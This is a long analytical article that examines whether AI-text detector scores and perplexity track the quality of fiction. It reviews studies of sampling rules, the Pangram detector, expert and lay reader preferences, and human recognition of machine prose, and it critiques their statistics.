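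Tan and colleagues drew 50,000 texts from a post-trained Llama 2 model under 25 sampling settings and scored them with a reward model. Average log-probability and average reward had a correlation of −0.93 across settings, but the rank correlation across individual texts was +0.38, an example of Simpson's paradox. Comparing settings would therefore suggest that less probable text is better, even though the more probable of two individual texts tends to score slightly higher. The reward model scored the helpfulness of answers, so neither correlation measures what readers want from fiction.

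*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) provides more direct evidence that post-training makes stories predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini had two families of small models write 1,389 very short stories across all stages of their training, and measured how surprising each story was to a base model from the other family. Post-training made the stories 7% to 9% less surprising per token in one family and 24% to 25% less in the other. Nearly all of the drop came in the first stage of post-training, when the model learns to imitate example answers.

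The first few tokens of any story are hard to predict because the measuring model has little context, and in a short piece these tokens make up much of the average. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's study, one "story" that consisted of the word "Silence" scored as extremely surprising. They dealt with this problem by putting the writing prompt in front of each story before measuring it. A detector doesn't have the prompt, so a perplexity-based method may make very short fiction look more human than it is.

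### Words that sampling rules exclude

Machine text is predictable partly because of the decoding method, rather than the model. Most methods choose the next token at random from a shortlist. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold, such as 0.9. Without a shortlist, the model would sometimes pick one of the thousands of tokens that are individually very unlikely and mostly wrong.

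But a shortlist also removes words that a writer might want. In the earlier sentence about the kettle, the model gave "water" a probability of 0.9 and "gin" 0.1. Nucleus sampling with a limit of 0.9 keeps only "water", so the model could never end the sentence with "gin".

Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *The Truncation Blind Spot*. They ran five open models over human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles and recorded where each model ranked the token the writer had used. The token usually ranked first or second, but the average rank was between 50 and 155 because writers occasionally chose one ranked very low. The table gives the share of the writers' tokens that common sampling rules would have excluded.

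| Sampling rule | Fiction | News | Wikipedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 most likely tokens | 18.1% | 15.7% | 20.4% | 18.1% |
| 50 most likely tokens | 8.0% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| Nucleus, limit 0.9 | 7.4% | 8.7% | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| Nucleus, limit 0.95 | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 3.9% |

At the strictest of these settings, a 300-token page of fiction would contain about 54 tokens that the model could not have produced in those places. Most of the excluded tokens are in words that carry the meaning. In a separate analysis with three sizes of GPT-2, a shortlist of ten excluded 42% of the tokens in nouns, verbs, adjectives and similar words, but only 12% of those in words like "the" and "of". For adverbs, verbs and adjectives, the figure was over half. A writer's choice of an unlikely verb isn't necessarily a good one.

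Machine text built from shortlisted tokens can be detected because it is more predictable on average than human text and tends to repeat itself more. Garcés Arias and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only two measurements, the mean log-likelihood under a separate model and the variety of two-, three- and four-word sequences. In tests on about 1.86 million machine texts and 5,261 human ones, the classifiers had an average AUROC of about 0.97. A classifier trained only on the output of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, did almost as well on five newer models as classifiers trained on those models' own output. Fiction was easier to classify than news (AUROC 0.98 against 0.96), probably because the human fiction was less predictable.

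It is less clear how much the shortlist itself causes the detectability. Lengthening it from 1 token to 15 lowered the AUROC from 0.988 to 0.924, as the explanation predicts, but at 50 tokens the AUROC rose again to 0.955. The researchers also tried rules that keep every token above a minimum probability, however many there are. With Qwen2, the version that excluded the fewest human choices lowered the AUROC by 0.14, but with GPT-2 XL, some of these rules made the text easier to detect.

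### Detectable text and badly rated text

Garcés Arias and colleagues tested whether machine-like text is also worse by comparing 300 human quality ratings with their classifier's estimate of the probability that a machine wrote each text. The ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, came from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025). The rank correlation was 0.097, which was not statistically significant. With a sample of this size, the true correlation could plausibly lie between roughly −0.02 and 0.21, which rules out a strong relation in either direction.

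Beam search was the most detectable method, with an AUROC of 0.997, and had the lowest average rating, 2.00. Contrastive search, which penalises tokens that would make the text repeat itself, averaged 2.30, and human text averaged 3.26. One might therefore expect a higher machine probability to go with a lower rating.

Even if beam search produces text that is easy to detect and poorly rated, ratings need not fall as machine probability rises across decoding methods. Suppose five texts have machine probabilities of 0.50, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00, and ratings of 2.1, 2.5, 2.8, 3.1 and 1.5. Ratings rise with probability for the first four texts, but the most machine-like text has the worst rating, so the rank correlation is exactly 0. Real decoding methods could easily produce a similar pattern. Sampling from a short list of likely tokens gives coherent text that is easy to detect. A longer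 list makes the text harder to detect but lets in more nonsense. Beam search, which searches for the most probable text, produces text that is both easy to detect and bad.

Two machine-written continuations of the same passage about a military officer's career were bad in different ways. Llama 3.1 with beam search had the officer command the 1st Battalion of a regiment, then the 2nd, then the 3rd, and so on, and the classifier gave this a machine probability of 1.00. Qwen2 with an extreme form of contrastive search produced strings of misspelt and broken words, which scored 0.88. The classifier correctly identified both as machine-written, but an editor could not have told from the scores that one was repetitive and the other unreadable. Low scores were not a reliable guide to quality either. In some settings, contrastive search was almost impossible to distinguish from human writing by these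 two measurements, with an AUROC of 0.53, although ratings for the method as a whole were nearly a point below those for human text.

These results come from short passages, mostly by small, old models, and from a classifier much simpler than Pangram or GPTZero. They are good evidence about scores that depend on predictability and repetition. A commercial detector could track quality better or worse.

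### How surprising professional fiction is

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) makes the strongest case that surprise is a mark of good writing. Literary critics have long valued ambiguity, and Keats praised writers who could remain in "uncertainties, Mysteries, doubts". Sui argues that language models lose this capacity when developers reward them for clear, confident and factual answers.

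The experiment used stories published in *The New Yorker* from 2010 to 2019 and a public collection of stories by skilled writers in workshops. Sui gave each of 28 open models a story up to a certain sentence and had it write the next sentence in the same number of tokens as the author's. Sui then used the same model to measure how surprising each sentence was. The author's sentence was typically two to four times as surprising per token as the model's own.

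Post-training usually widened the gap. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, the ratio on *The New Yorker*'s stories rose from 2.2 in the base version to 3.9 in the post-trained one, but the ratio hardly changed for Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small. None of the models used a shortlist in this experiment, so sampling rules cannot be the only reason machine prose is predictable.

Much of the two- to fourfold gap arises because Sui scored each model's sentences with the model that wrote them. A model's own sentences are easy for it to predict because it drew them from its own probabilities. When Sui instead used Llama 3.1 to score sentences by four other models, the human sentences were still more surprising in every comparison, but only by a factor of 1.02 to 1.16. A detector without access to the source model would have only this smaller difference to work with.

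Sui therefore gives more weight to a second measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the amount by which the story so far helps to predict the next sentence. For a sentence of $n$ tokens after a context $c$, it is

$$\mathrm{PMI}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p(x_i\mid c,x_{<i})-\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right]$$

If a sentence has a mean log-likelihood of −2.0 after the story and −3.5 on its own, its PMI is 1.5. A high value means the sentence follows closely from what came before. The models' sentences had higher PMI than the authors' in every case, by 1.4 to 2.6. With Llama 3.1 as the independent measure, the difference shrank by more than half but didn't disappear.

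Sui repeated the experiment with eight post-trained models on student essays, news and Reddit fiction, and the gap in PMI was largest for fiction. The median gap was 2.15 for fiction, 1.71 for essays and 1.73 for news, and a variant of the measure gave the same pattern. The ratio of plain surprise varied little by genre, at 3.1 for both fiction and essays and 3.3 for news. Models therefore seem to stick more closely to the context than people do, especially in stories, even though their word-by-word predictability is much the same in every genre.

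These results don't show that more surprising sentences are better. Sui tested that with a writing quality reward model, a program trained on experts' edits and preferences, rather than with human ratings. The average correlation between surprise and the program's score was 0.07 for the human continuations and 0.11 for the models', so surprise accounted for about 1% of the variation in scores, or less. The correlations were positive for nearly all the models, and Sui reasonably points out that one ingredient of good writing shouldn't be expected to explain much by itself. But they are too weak to support the paper's conclusion that the gap is "strongly" correlated with quality.

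The correlation was weakest, at 0.02, for the human sentences in *The New Yorker*, where the writing was probably best. Sui suggests that professionally edited fiction may already be about as surprising as it should be, leaving little room for improvement. It is equally possible that the reward model can't distinguish between very good stories. Sui also looked for an inverted U, with quality highest at a high but not extreme level of surprise. For human writing, this pattern appeared with most models in the workshop stories and with none in the other two collections.

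Another problem with the test is that the reward model scored passages of 150 to 400 words, each made up of the story so far and one new sentence, while Sui measured surprise only for the new sentence. Most of each score therefore depended on text that Sui didn't measure. The test also covered only openings, because every passage started at the beginning of a story. A comparison of whole stories might find a stronger relation.

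Randomness alone doesn't produce the kind of surprise that Sui has in mind. In a smaller test, Sui raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model more likely to choose improbable tokens. Three of the four models remained far more predictable than the human authors. The fourth, Llama 3.1, produced text as surprising as human writing only at a temperature where its sentences stopped making sense.

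### What readers' own ratings add

Human ratings showed the opposite relation. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) asked readers to rate 100 stories from Reddit and 100 by five language models on 11 qualities, without telling them where the stories came from. Perplexity had weak negative correlations with almost all of the ratings, meaning that these readers slightly preferred the more predictable stories. The strongest correlations were −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration, or how richly developed a story seemed.

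Part of the negative correlation between perplexity and ratings may come from mixing human and machine stories. Readers rated the machine stories higher for elaboration, by 3.54 to 3.17 out of 5. The machine stories probably also had lower perplexity, and if so, the difference between the groups would be enough to produce a negative correlation. This explanation works less well for effectiveness, where the two groups' ratings were close.

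The kind of writer probably also matters. Typing errors, confusing sentences and abrupt changes of tense can make amateur stories on Reddit more surprising to a language model, and readers would mark the stories down for them. An editor at *The New Yorker* would have removed most such surprises and left the deliberate ones. The Reddit stories could lie mostly on the falling side of an inverted U, where more surprise makes a story worse, and the workshop stories on the rising side, where it still helps. Nobody has tested this directly by having the same readers rate both kinds of story. Until someone does, the readers' ratings deserve more weight than the reward model's as evidence of what readers like, although the Reddit stories are a poor stand-in for published fiction.

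An average over a whole text also doesn't show which words are surprising. Saakyan and colleagues looked at single phrases instead and found that about a quarter of those that expert readers judged creative had below-average perplexity. Sometimes the creative choice is one unexpected word in an otherwise plain passage, which barely changes the average. On a 300-token page, changing "water" to "gin" in the kettle sentence would lower the mean log-likelihood by about 0.007.

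## Reader experiments that compare detector scores with judgements of creative writing

Two experiments compared scores from Pangram, a commercial detector, with the judgements of professional writers. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the analyses compared different sets of texts. Saakyan and colleagues found no evidence that passages with higher Pangram scores contain fewer creative phrases. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon found that expert readers were much less likely to choose excerpts with higher Pangram scores.

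### Creative phrases in magazine fiction

Saakyan and colleagues recruited 26 professional writers through the mailing lists of leading MFA programmes and a freelancing site. The writers read 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in *The New Yorker* and 50 machine-written counterparts. To make each counterpart, the researchers summarised a human passage in one sentence and asked a model to write a passage of similar length from the summary, in the original author's style. Two open models, OLMo and its larger successor OLMo 2, wrote 25 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each wrote five more for a follow-up.

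The writers judged individual phrases in each passage. Software split the passage at the punctuation marks and highlighted about half of the resulting expressions. A writer then judged whether each highlighted expression made sense by itself, fit the context and was novel, the three conditions for a creative phrase. Writers had to give a reason whenever they called something novel, and they could mark creative phrases that the software had not highlighted. One story compares a felled pine branch on a roof to "the severed hand of a giant", which a writer called "delightfully fresh and original".

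Three writers read each passage in the main study and four read each passage in the follow-up, producing 8,618 ratings of 2,783 expressions. The writers called about 7% of expressions novel and said that about 8% did not fit their context. The reported kappa for agreement about novelty is 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This version of kappa assumes that someone guessing would say yes half the time, but writers who called 7% of expressions novel at random would reach about 0.74. The judgements are therefore noisier than the reported kappa suggests, which makes any relation with a detector score harder to find.

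Pangram gave every machine-written passage a score of 100% and the human passages various small scores. Saakyan and colleagues took the logarithm of each passage's score, converted it to standard deviations from the average ($z$), and used it to predict whether a writer would call an expression creative:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{creative})}{1-P(\text{creative})}=a+b\,z+u_{\text{writer}}+v_{\text{passage}}$$

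The last two terms account for differences in how generous the writers are and how many creative phrases the passages contain. The coefficient $b$ was 0.05 (*p* = 0.60), an odds ratio of 1.05 for each standard deviation. When the researchers predicted fit with the context instead, $b$ was −0.25 (*p* = 0.09), an odds ratio of 0.78. Expressions in higher-scoring passages were slightly more likely to be judged creative and slightly less likely to be judged to fit, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

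This is puzzling, because the same writers found more creative phrases in the human passages. For a typical writer and passage, the estimated chance that an expression counted as creative was 4.4% in human text, 2.3% in OLMo's and 2.6% in OLMo 2's. The rates for GPT-5 and Claude were about as low as OLMo's. All the machine passages had AI-likelihood scores of 100% and all the human ones had low scores, so higher scores went with fewer creative phrases across the whole collection. A regression on all the passages should have shown this.

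### Which passages the regression used

The regression almost certainly left out the machine-written passages. Saakyan and colleagues do not say so, but four details in their appendix point that way:

- The regression for creativity used 7,430 ratings, while a similar one that covered human and OLMo passages used 15,725. For fit with the context, the numbers were 3,466 and 7,455. Both times, the score regression had just under half the ratings, as it would if it covered only the human half of the passages.
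- The constant $a$ was −3.08, exactly the value that the researchers estimated for human text when they compared sources. Adding the machine passages should have lowered it to around −3.4.
- The appendix plots the distribution of scores for human-written text only.
- In log odds, machine text was about 0.6 below human text. If half the passages score very low and half score 100%, the two groups are about two standard deviations apart, so $b$ should be about −0.3. The 95% confidence interval for the reported value runs from −0.16 to 0.27, which excludes −0.3.

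(The creativity regressions have more ratings than the 8,618 mentioned above because they include the phrases that writers marked for themselves. Each of those counts as not creative for every reader who did not mark it.)

On this reading, the regression tests only whether, among passages that people wrote for the same magazine, those with slightly higher scores have fewer creative phrases. It gave no evidence that they do, which is compatible with a large difference between human and machine passages.

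The 7,430 ratings are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only 49 passages and every expression in a passage shares that passage's score. At one standard deviation above the average score, the share of creative expressions could plausibly be from 3.8% to 5.7%, compared with 4.4% at the average. A strong relation is unlikely, but a modest one in either direction is possible.

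Taking logarithms may have made the scores less informative. On a logarithmic scale, 0.004 and 0.012 are as far apart as 0.2 and 0.6. But the order of two very low scores means little, so much of the variation the regression used may have been meaningless. If so, the regression would have found no relationship even if chatbot-like prose were less creative.

The experiment can't show whether scores track creativity among machine-written passages, because those passages all had the same score. It also can't show that a detector is worse than other automatic measures. Saakyan and colleagues contrast the detector's failure with the success of a writing quality reward model, but they tested that model on human and machine passages together, which is an easier task.

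### Imitations of fifty authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes imitate 50 well-known authors, including Virginia Woolf, Stephen King and Sally Rooney. For each excerpt of up to 450 words, the writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen in the excerpt. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024, worked from the same instructions. The researchers paired the resulting 150 human excerpts and 150 machine excerpts by the author they imitated.

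For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works, except for the passage it would imitate. Each copy wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with all three human excerpts for that author.

Readers compared the excerpts in each pair without being told who or what had written them. To judge quality, they chose the better-written excerpt. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The 516 general readers were native English speakers with a college degree, recruited online. For each question, three experts and about 20 general readers judged every pair, making 10,920 judgements in all.

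The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the machine excerpt over the human one.

| Machine writer | Experts, quality | Experts, style | General readers, quality | General readers, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 32% | 62% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 38% | 60% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 17% | 50% | 45% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the author's books | 58% | 74% | 70% | 80% |

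The paper reports these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. For experts judging the quality of prompted excerpts, the odds ratio is 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing. But experts chose the human excerpt in about 73% of these comparisons, a little under three times as often as the machine one. The figures differ because each comparison enters the analysis twice, once for each excerpt, which in effect squares the ordinary odds. The odds of choosing the machine excerpt are 27 to 73, or 0.37, and the odds of choosing the human one are 73 to 27, or 2.7. Dividing the first by the second gives about 0.14, close to the reported figure. The odds ratio of 1.87 for fine-tuned excerpts likewise corresponds to a fairly narrow preference for the machine excerpt, 58% to 42%.

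### Whether the score adds anything to the source

The researchers next tested whether Pangram's score predicted which excerpts readers would choose. For experts judging prompted and human excerpts, the coefficient on the score was −2.01 for quality and −1.85 for style, and neither could plausibly be due to chance. Each coefficient is for a one-unit increase, which covers the whole scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine-written).

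Few excerpts scored between those two ends. Pangram flagged none of the human excerpts and all but four or five of the 150 prompted ones. The score was therefore almost equivalent to a "human" or "machine" label, and the regression had no separate term for who or what wrote each excerpt.

If the score only identified the source, its coefficient should match the plain difference between human and prompted writing. The study's supplement contains both sets of figures in log odds.

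| Readers and question | Prompted compared with human | Score of 1 compared with 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | −2.02 | −2.01 |
| Experts, style | −1.85 | −1.85 |
| General readers, quality | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| General readers, style | +0.06 | +0.03 |

The two columns are nearly identical, so replacing Pangram's scores with the true source of each excerpt would have given practically the same result. On this evidence, the finding that experts dislike high-scoring text is the same as the finding that they preferred MFA writers to three prompted models.

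The study also predicts preferences for scores in between. For quality, the predicted chance that an expert would choose an excerpt falls from 69% at a score of 0.1 to 50% at 0.5 and 31% at 0.9. Readers judged hardly any excerpts with middling scores, so the predictions in the middle come from a regression curve that joins two clusters of texts at the ends. The prediction for a score of 0.5 therefore can't tell us how experts would rate a story half written by a machine.

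Differences among the prompted excerpts suggest that the score fails to reflect a good deal of what experts care about. Experts chose Claude's excerpts over human ones 43% of the time and those of GPT-4o and Gemini 19% of the time, yet Pangram flagged nearly all the excerpts by all three models. Even if all five excerpts that Pangram may have missed were Claude's, and every expert preferred them to the human excerpts, experts would still have chosen Claude's other 45 excerpts, all of them flagged, about 37% of the time. Those assumptions favour the detector, but the rate is still about twice that for the flagged excerpts by GPT-4o and Gemini.

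The obvious remedy is a regression that includes both the score and the source, but for prompted writing the result would depend almost entirely on the four or five excerpts that Pangram missed. Each excerpt had three expert readers per question, which gives only 12 to 15 expert judgements of quality.

### Across sources and within them

The same AI-likelihood score can look useful in one mixed collection and useless in another. In an invented example with three sources, experts give each of twelve excerpts a mark out of 10.

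| Source | Scores of the four excerpts | Ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 8, 6, 6, 8 | 7 |
| Prompted model | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 2, 4, 4, 2 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 7, 9, 9, 7 | 8 |

The correlation between score and rating is −0.89 across the eight human and prompted excerpts, but 0 within each group of four. An editor who had to cut a mixed pile from eight to four could do it well by keeping the excerpts with the lowest scores. Using the scores again to pick the best two of those four would be no better than choosing at random.

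When the fine-tuned excerpts replace the prompted ones, the correlation across the eight excerpts is 0, compared with −0.89 before. The second collection contains no text that the detector scores as machine-like, so the change doesn't show that fine-tuning stopped experts from minding machine-like prose. They may dislike it as much as ever.

The two real studies fit this pattern. In both, experts favoured human writing over ordinary machine writing. Only Saakyan and colleagues appear to have looked at human writing alone, and they found no relation between detector scores and judgements within it. The studies also measured different things, and a passage can have few creative phrases yet still be the better-written one of a pair, but that difference isn't needed to explain the results.

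### What changed after fine-tuning

Pangram flagged one of the 30 fine-tuned excerpts (3%). With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 17%, still far below the 97% for prompted writing. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones.

For experts judging quality, the coefficient on the score changed from −2.01 to about +0.89. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon found this change statistically significant (*p* < 0.001) and interpret it as the removal of a penalty for detectable AI writing. That interpretation relies heavily on very few texts. Their model predicts that experts would choose a fine-tuned excerpt with a score of 0.9 about 68% of the time, but the confidence interval is 37% to 89%. Only one excerpt scored that high, and it had nine expert judgements of quality.

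Even that interval may be too narrow. The analysis accounts for each reader judging several pairs, but not for the fact that the same 30 machine excerpts were reused across pairs. The researchers had planned a model with a separate term for each writing prompt, which would have partly solved this problem, but they dropped it when the software failed to find a stable solution.

The preference for the fine-tuned excerpts is better supported than the change in the coefficient. It rests on 90 pairs, and experts chose the fine-tuned excerpt in 58% of quality comparisons (confidence interval 52% to 64%). However, the researchers had GPT-4o correct the fine-tuned excerpts for grammar, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies before anyone judged them. They also regenerated the few that copied an author's words or left out part of the required content. Some of the human excerpts still have spelling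 mistakes, so the fine-tuned excerpts may have benefited from better copy-editing. Copy-editing is less likely to explain the experts' 74% preference for the fine-tuned excerpts on style.

The fine-tuned excerpts, one for each author imitated, also varied widely in quality despite their low scores. Across both groups of readers, the share who thought the machine excerpt better written ranged from 49% for the imitations of Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 93% for the imitation of Cheryl Strayed. With 72 judgements per excerpt, chance would normally move a result by no more than about 11 percentage points either way. Some of the range must come from the human excerpts, which were stronger for some authors than others. But Pangram flagged only one of the 30 fine-tuned excerpts, so an editor could not have used its verdicts to predict which ones readers would like.

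Fine-tuning removed most of what the detector responds to and also taught the model how a particular author writes. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes on readers. In Anand and colleagues' experiment, suppressing the assistant style inside a model lowered the detector scores but made the prose slightly worse, which suggests that removing what the detector responds to isn't enough by itself to improve the writing. The improvement in the imitations probably came more from what the model learned from the books.

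### Clichés

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon also looked for features of the prose that might connect high scores with low preference. They had Claude Opus 4.1 list the clichés in each excerpt. Two of the researchers checked the lists separately, and a phrase counted only if both considered it a cliché. Cliché density is the percentage of an excerpt's words that belong to clichés, so a 400-word excerpt with three four-word clichés has a density of 3%. Across all 330 excerpts, cliché density had a correlation of 0.60 with Pangram's score.

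The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the association between two variables can be explained by a third. For prompted writing, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the association between the score and experts' preferences, which would be about −0.33 of the −2.01 coefficient for quality. Cliché density and two other measures of style together accounted for 25.4%. Clichés are plausibly part of what experts disliked, but most of the association has some other explanation.

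After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for 1.3% of the negative association between detector scores and readers' judgements, down from 16.4%. The 1.3% is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers take this as a sign that fine-tuning removes artificial features of the prose rather than merely hiding them. They may be right, but the drop is weak evidence, because hardly any negative association was left after fine-tuning and a share of such a small association isn't informative.

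The correlation of 0.60 has the same weakness as the main result, because it also mixes sources. If prompted models use more clichés than people and also get higher detector scores, the two measures will correlate even if they are unrelated within each group. Mediation analysis can't rule this out. Clichés may also stand in for other, unmeasured habits of prompted prose, such as explaining too much.

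The experts' written reasons suggest that clichés were only one of several problems. In one pair, a man comes out to everyone he knows by email and is oddly disappointed when nobody minds. GPT-4o's prompted version, an imitation of Tony Tulathimutte, compares email subject lines to tarot cards and the following weeks to an overcooked noodle. All three experts preferred the human version. One objected to reactions that "unspooled in unrelenting technicolor" and asked, "Why would technicolor unspool?" Two complained that the last line explained what the paragraph had already shown. A strained metaphor is almost the opposite of a cliché, so it wouldn't necessarily raise cliché density, and neither would a redundant ending.

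Three experts also compared the fine-tuned version of the scene with the same human excerpt, and all preferred the fine-tuned version. They praised its humour and strong narrative voice. Tulathimutte was nevertheless the hardest author to imitate. Across all readers, only 18% of style judgements favoured the fine-tuned excerpt, although 56% of quality judgements did.

### Different readers and different human writers

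General readers chose prompted excerpts slightly more often than human ones for quality, so their predicted preference for an excerpt rose with its score, from 44% at 0.1 to 56% at 0.9. The score made practically no difference to their preferences for style. A high score from the same detector on the same excerpts was therefore a mildly positive sign of quality for general readers but a negative one for the other group.

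General readers also agreed with each other much less than the experts did, with a kappa of 0.08 compared with 0.41 on the quality of prompted and human excerpts. This kappa is a stricter version of the statistic than the one Saakyan and colleagues used. When 19 readers of the same pair barely agree on which excerpt is better, no detector score or other single number for the text can predict their individual choices well. Still, their average preference for machine writing was too consistent to be noise.

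*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports similar results from an experiment with the same design. In this experiment, 28 experts and 131 lay readers judged imitations of 50 authors. Experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models were only prompted, but preferred the machine writing in 62% of cases after the models were fine-tuned. Lay readers preferred the machine writing in both conditions. This is a companion study, so it isn't independent confirmation. Its percentages for experts are higher than the 73% and 58% above, possibly because they are based on the majority verdict for each pair instead of single votes.

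Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times* that gives some outside support for the general readers' preference. More than 86,000 readers compared human and machine passages, and 54% preferred the machine's. These readers chose to take the quiz, so they aren't a representative sample, but the result is close to the 57% of quality comparisons in which the study's general readers chose a prompted excerpt.

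The relation between score and quality also depends on which human writers are in the sample. Saakyan and colleagues used fiction from *The New Yorker*, and the imitation study used graduates and students of selective writing programmes. Tutone and colleagues compared amateur stories from Reddit with stories by language models. Readers' ratings differed significantly on only two of 11 qualities, elaboration and authenticity, and they rated the language models' stories higher on both. If a detector had separated those 200 stories perfectly, its scores would have had little relation to most of the ratings, and higher scores would have gone with greater authenticity.

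The choice of models matters for the same reason. The prompted excerpts that experts disliked came from models that are now two years old, and even then Claude came fairly close to the human writers on quality. Epoch AI's test showed that Pangram still detects text from newer models. If the models' prose has improved since 2024 while their scores have stayed near 1, a new expert comparison of machine and human stories would show a weaker link between score and preference, even with an equally accurate detector.

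## How readers recognise machine-written fiction and how authorship labels change their ratings

The readers in both experiments judged texts without authorship labels, but some probably guessed which ones a machine had written. People tend to give lower ratings to writing they believe is machine-made, so a link between detector scores and ratings can come partly from readers' beliefs about whether a machine wrote the text.

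### Cues that practised readers use

The most detailed evidence on recognition concerns non-fiction. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, took 150 articles from eight American publications and had models write 150 more from the same titles and subtitles. Readers labelled each article human or AI, in five batches of 60, and explained why. For the last batch, OpenAI's o1-pro was told to avoid the known marks of AI prose.

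Four people who did not use chatbots for writing did little better than guessing on the first batch. They caught 57% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human-written ones, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five people who often used chatbots to write or edit did far better, and their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles.

| Who or what judged the articles | Machine articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Caught in the disguised batch |
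|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five experts | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Least accurate of the five | 59% | 2% | 0% |
| Pangram (early 2025) | 98% | 2% | 90% |
| GPTZero | 85% | 0.7% | 47% |
| Binoculars | 67% | 1.3% | 7% |

The paper's title overstates the finding, because frequent use of ChatGPT wasn't enough to make someone an expert. After one reader did very well in the first trial, the researchers recruited ten more people who regularly used chatbots and edited their output. Five failed a short test on difficult articles, and a sixth failed to reach 90% on the first full batch. Only the other four batches fairly measure the experts' accuracy, because the researchers used the first to help select them. On those four, the experts' vote was correct for 239 of 240 articles.

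The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. They looked for overused words such as "testament" and "crucial", for "not only … but also", and for lists of exactly three things. One expert also noticed repeated names, and about two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet included an Emily or a Sarah. The non-experts wrongly suspected any unusual word or neutral tone. They also took correct grammar as a sign of a human author, although human writers make more mistakes than the models do.

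Some of the experts' cues resemble what a classifier could learn from word patterns. But when the experts judged originality, they partly meant that an article had bored or failed to surprise them, so their guesses about who wrote a text included a judgement of its quality. The cues can also mislead. The least accurate expert took slang and contractions as signs of human writing, and caught none of the disguised articles after o1-pro began to use both.

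Less practised readers may not notice any of what a detector measures. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms of AI-generated writing*, human raters judged texts that ranged from wholly human-written to wholly machine-written, with edited versions in between. They identified 19% of the texts correctly, and their ratings showed no agreement with the scores of three detectors.

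These results may not carry over to fiction, because articles have no plot and short stories rarely quote scientists. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer ran a small pilot with 30 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 30 machine-written counterparts. The four non-experts identified 62.5% of the machine stories. The published averages imply that the fifth reader, who later became one of the experts, identified about 97%. But many of the Reddit stories were recognisably human because their writers typed in capitals or wrote "u" for "you", which is rare in published fiction.

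### Recognising a machine story and liking it

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, tested recognition on very short fiction. About 60 people and 60 language models wrote stories of up to five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two experts rated all 431 usable stories for creativity and guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one. The experts were psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, so "expert" is a weaker description here than in the studies with MFA graduates. Three language models judged the same stories, and 96 untrained readers judged 273 of them.

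| Judges | Correct guesses about the author | Creativity of human stories (out of 5) | Creativity of machine stories (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts | 81% | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Language models | 71% | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The non-experts identified most of the machine stories and still rated them as more creative than the human ones, so recognising machine prose doesn't always make readers think less of it. For the same stories, an accurate detector's scores would have correlated negatively with the experts' ratings and positively with the non-experts' ratings.

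Ismayilzada and colleagues then looked for features that predicted the creativity ratings. Experts gave higher ratings to stories whose content differed from that of other stories built on the same three words. Non-experts and language models gave such stories lower ratings and preferred stories with more distinct words. The machine stories used more distinct words and resembled each other more (the phrase "in the heart of the" appeared in them 33 times), so these patterns partly reflect whether each group preferred human or machine stories.

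Expertise may not fully explain the difference between the two groups, because the experts also read many more stories. Each expert read over 100 stories for every set of three words, and must have grown tired of repeated phrases like "the heart of the bustling...". Each non-expert read only about 14 stories, and a phrase that is stale by the fiftieth story can seem good in the first. An editor who reads submissions in bulk is therefore closer to the experts' position, whatever her training, while someone who buys one book is closer to the non-experts'.

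### Reader profiles

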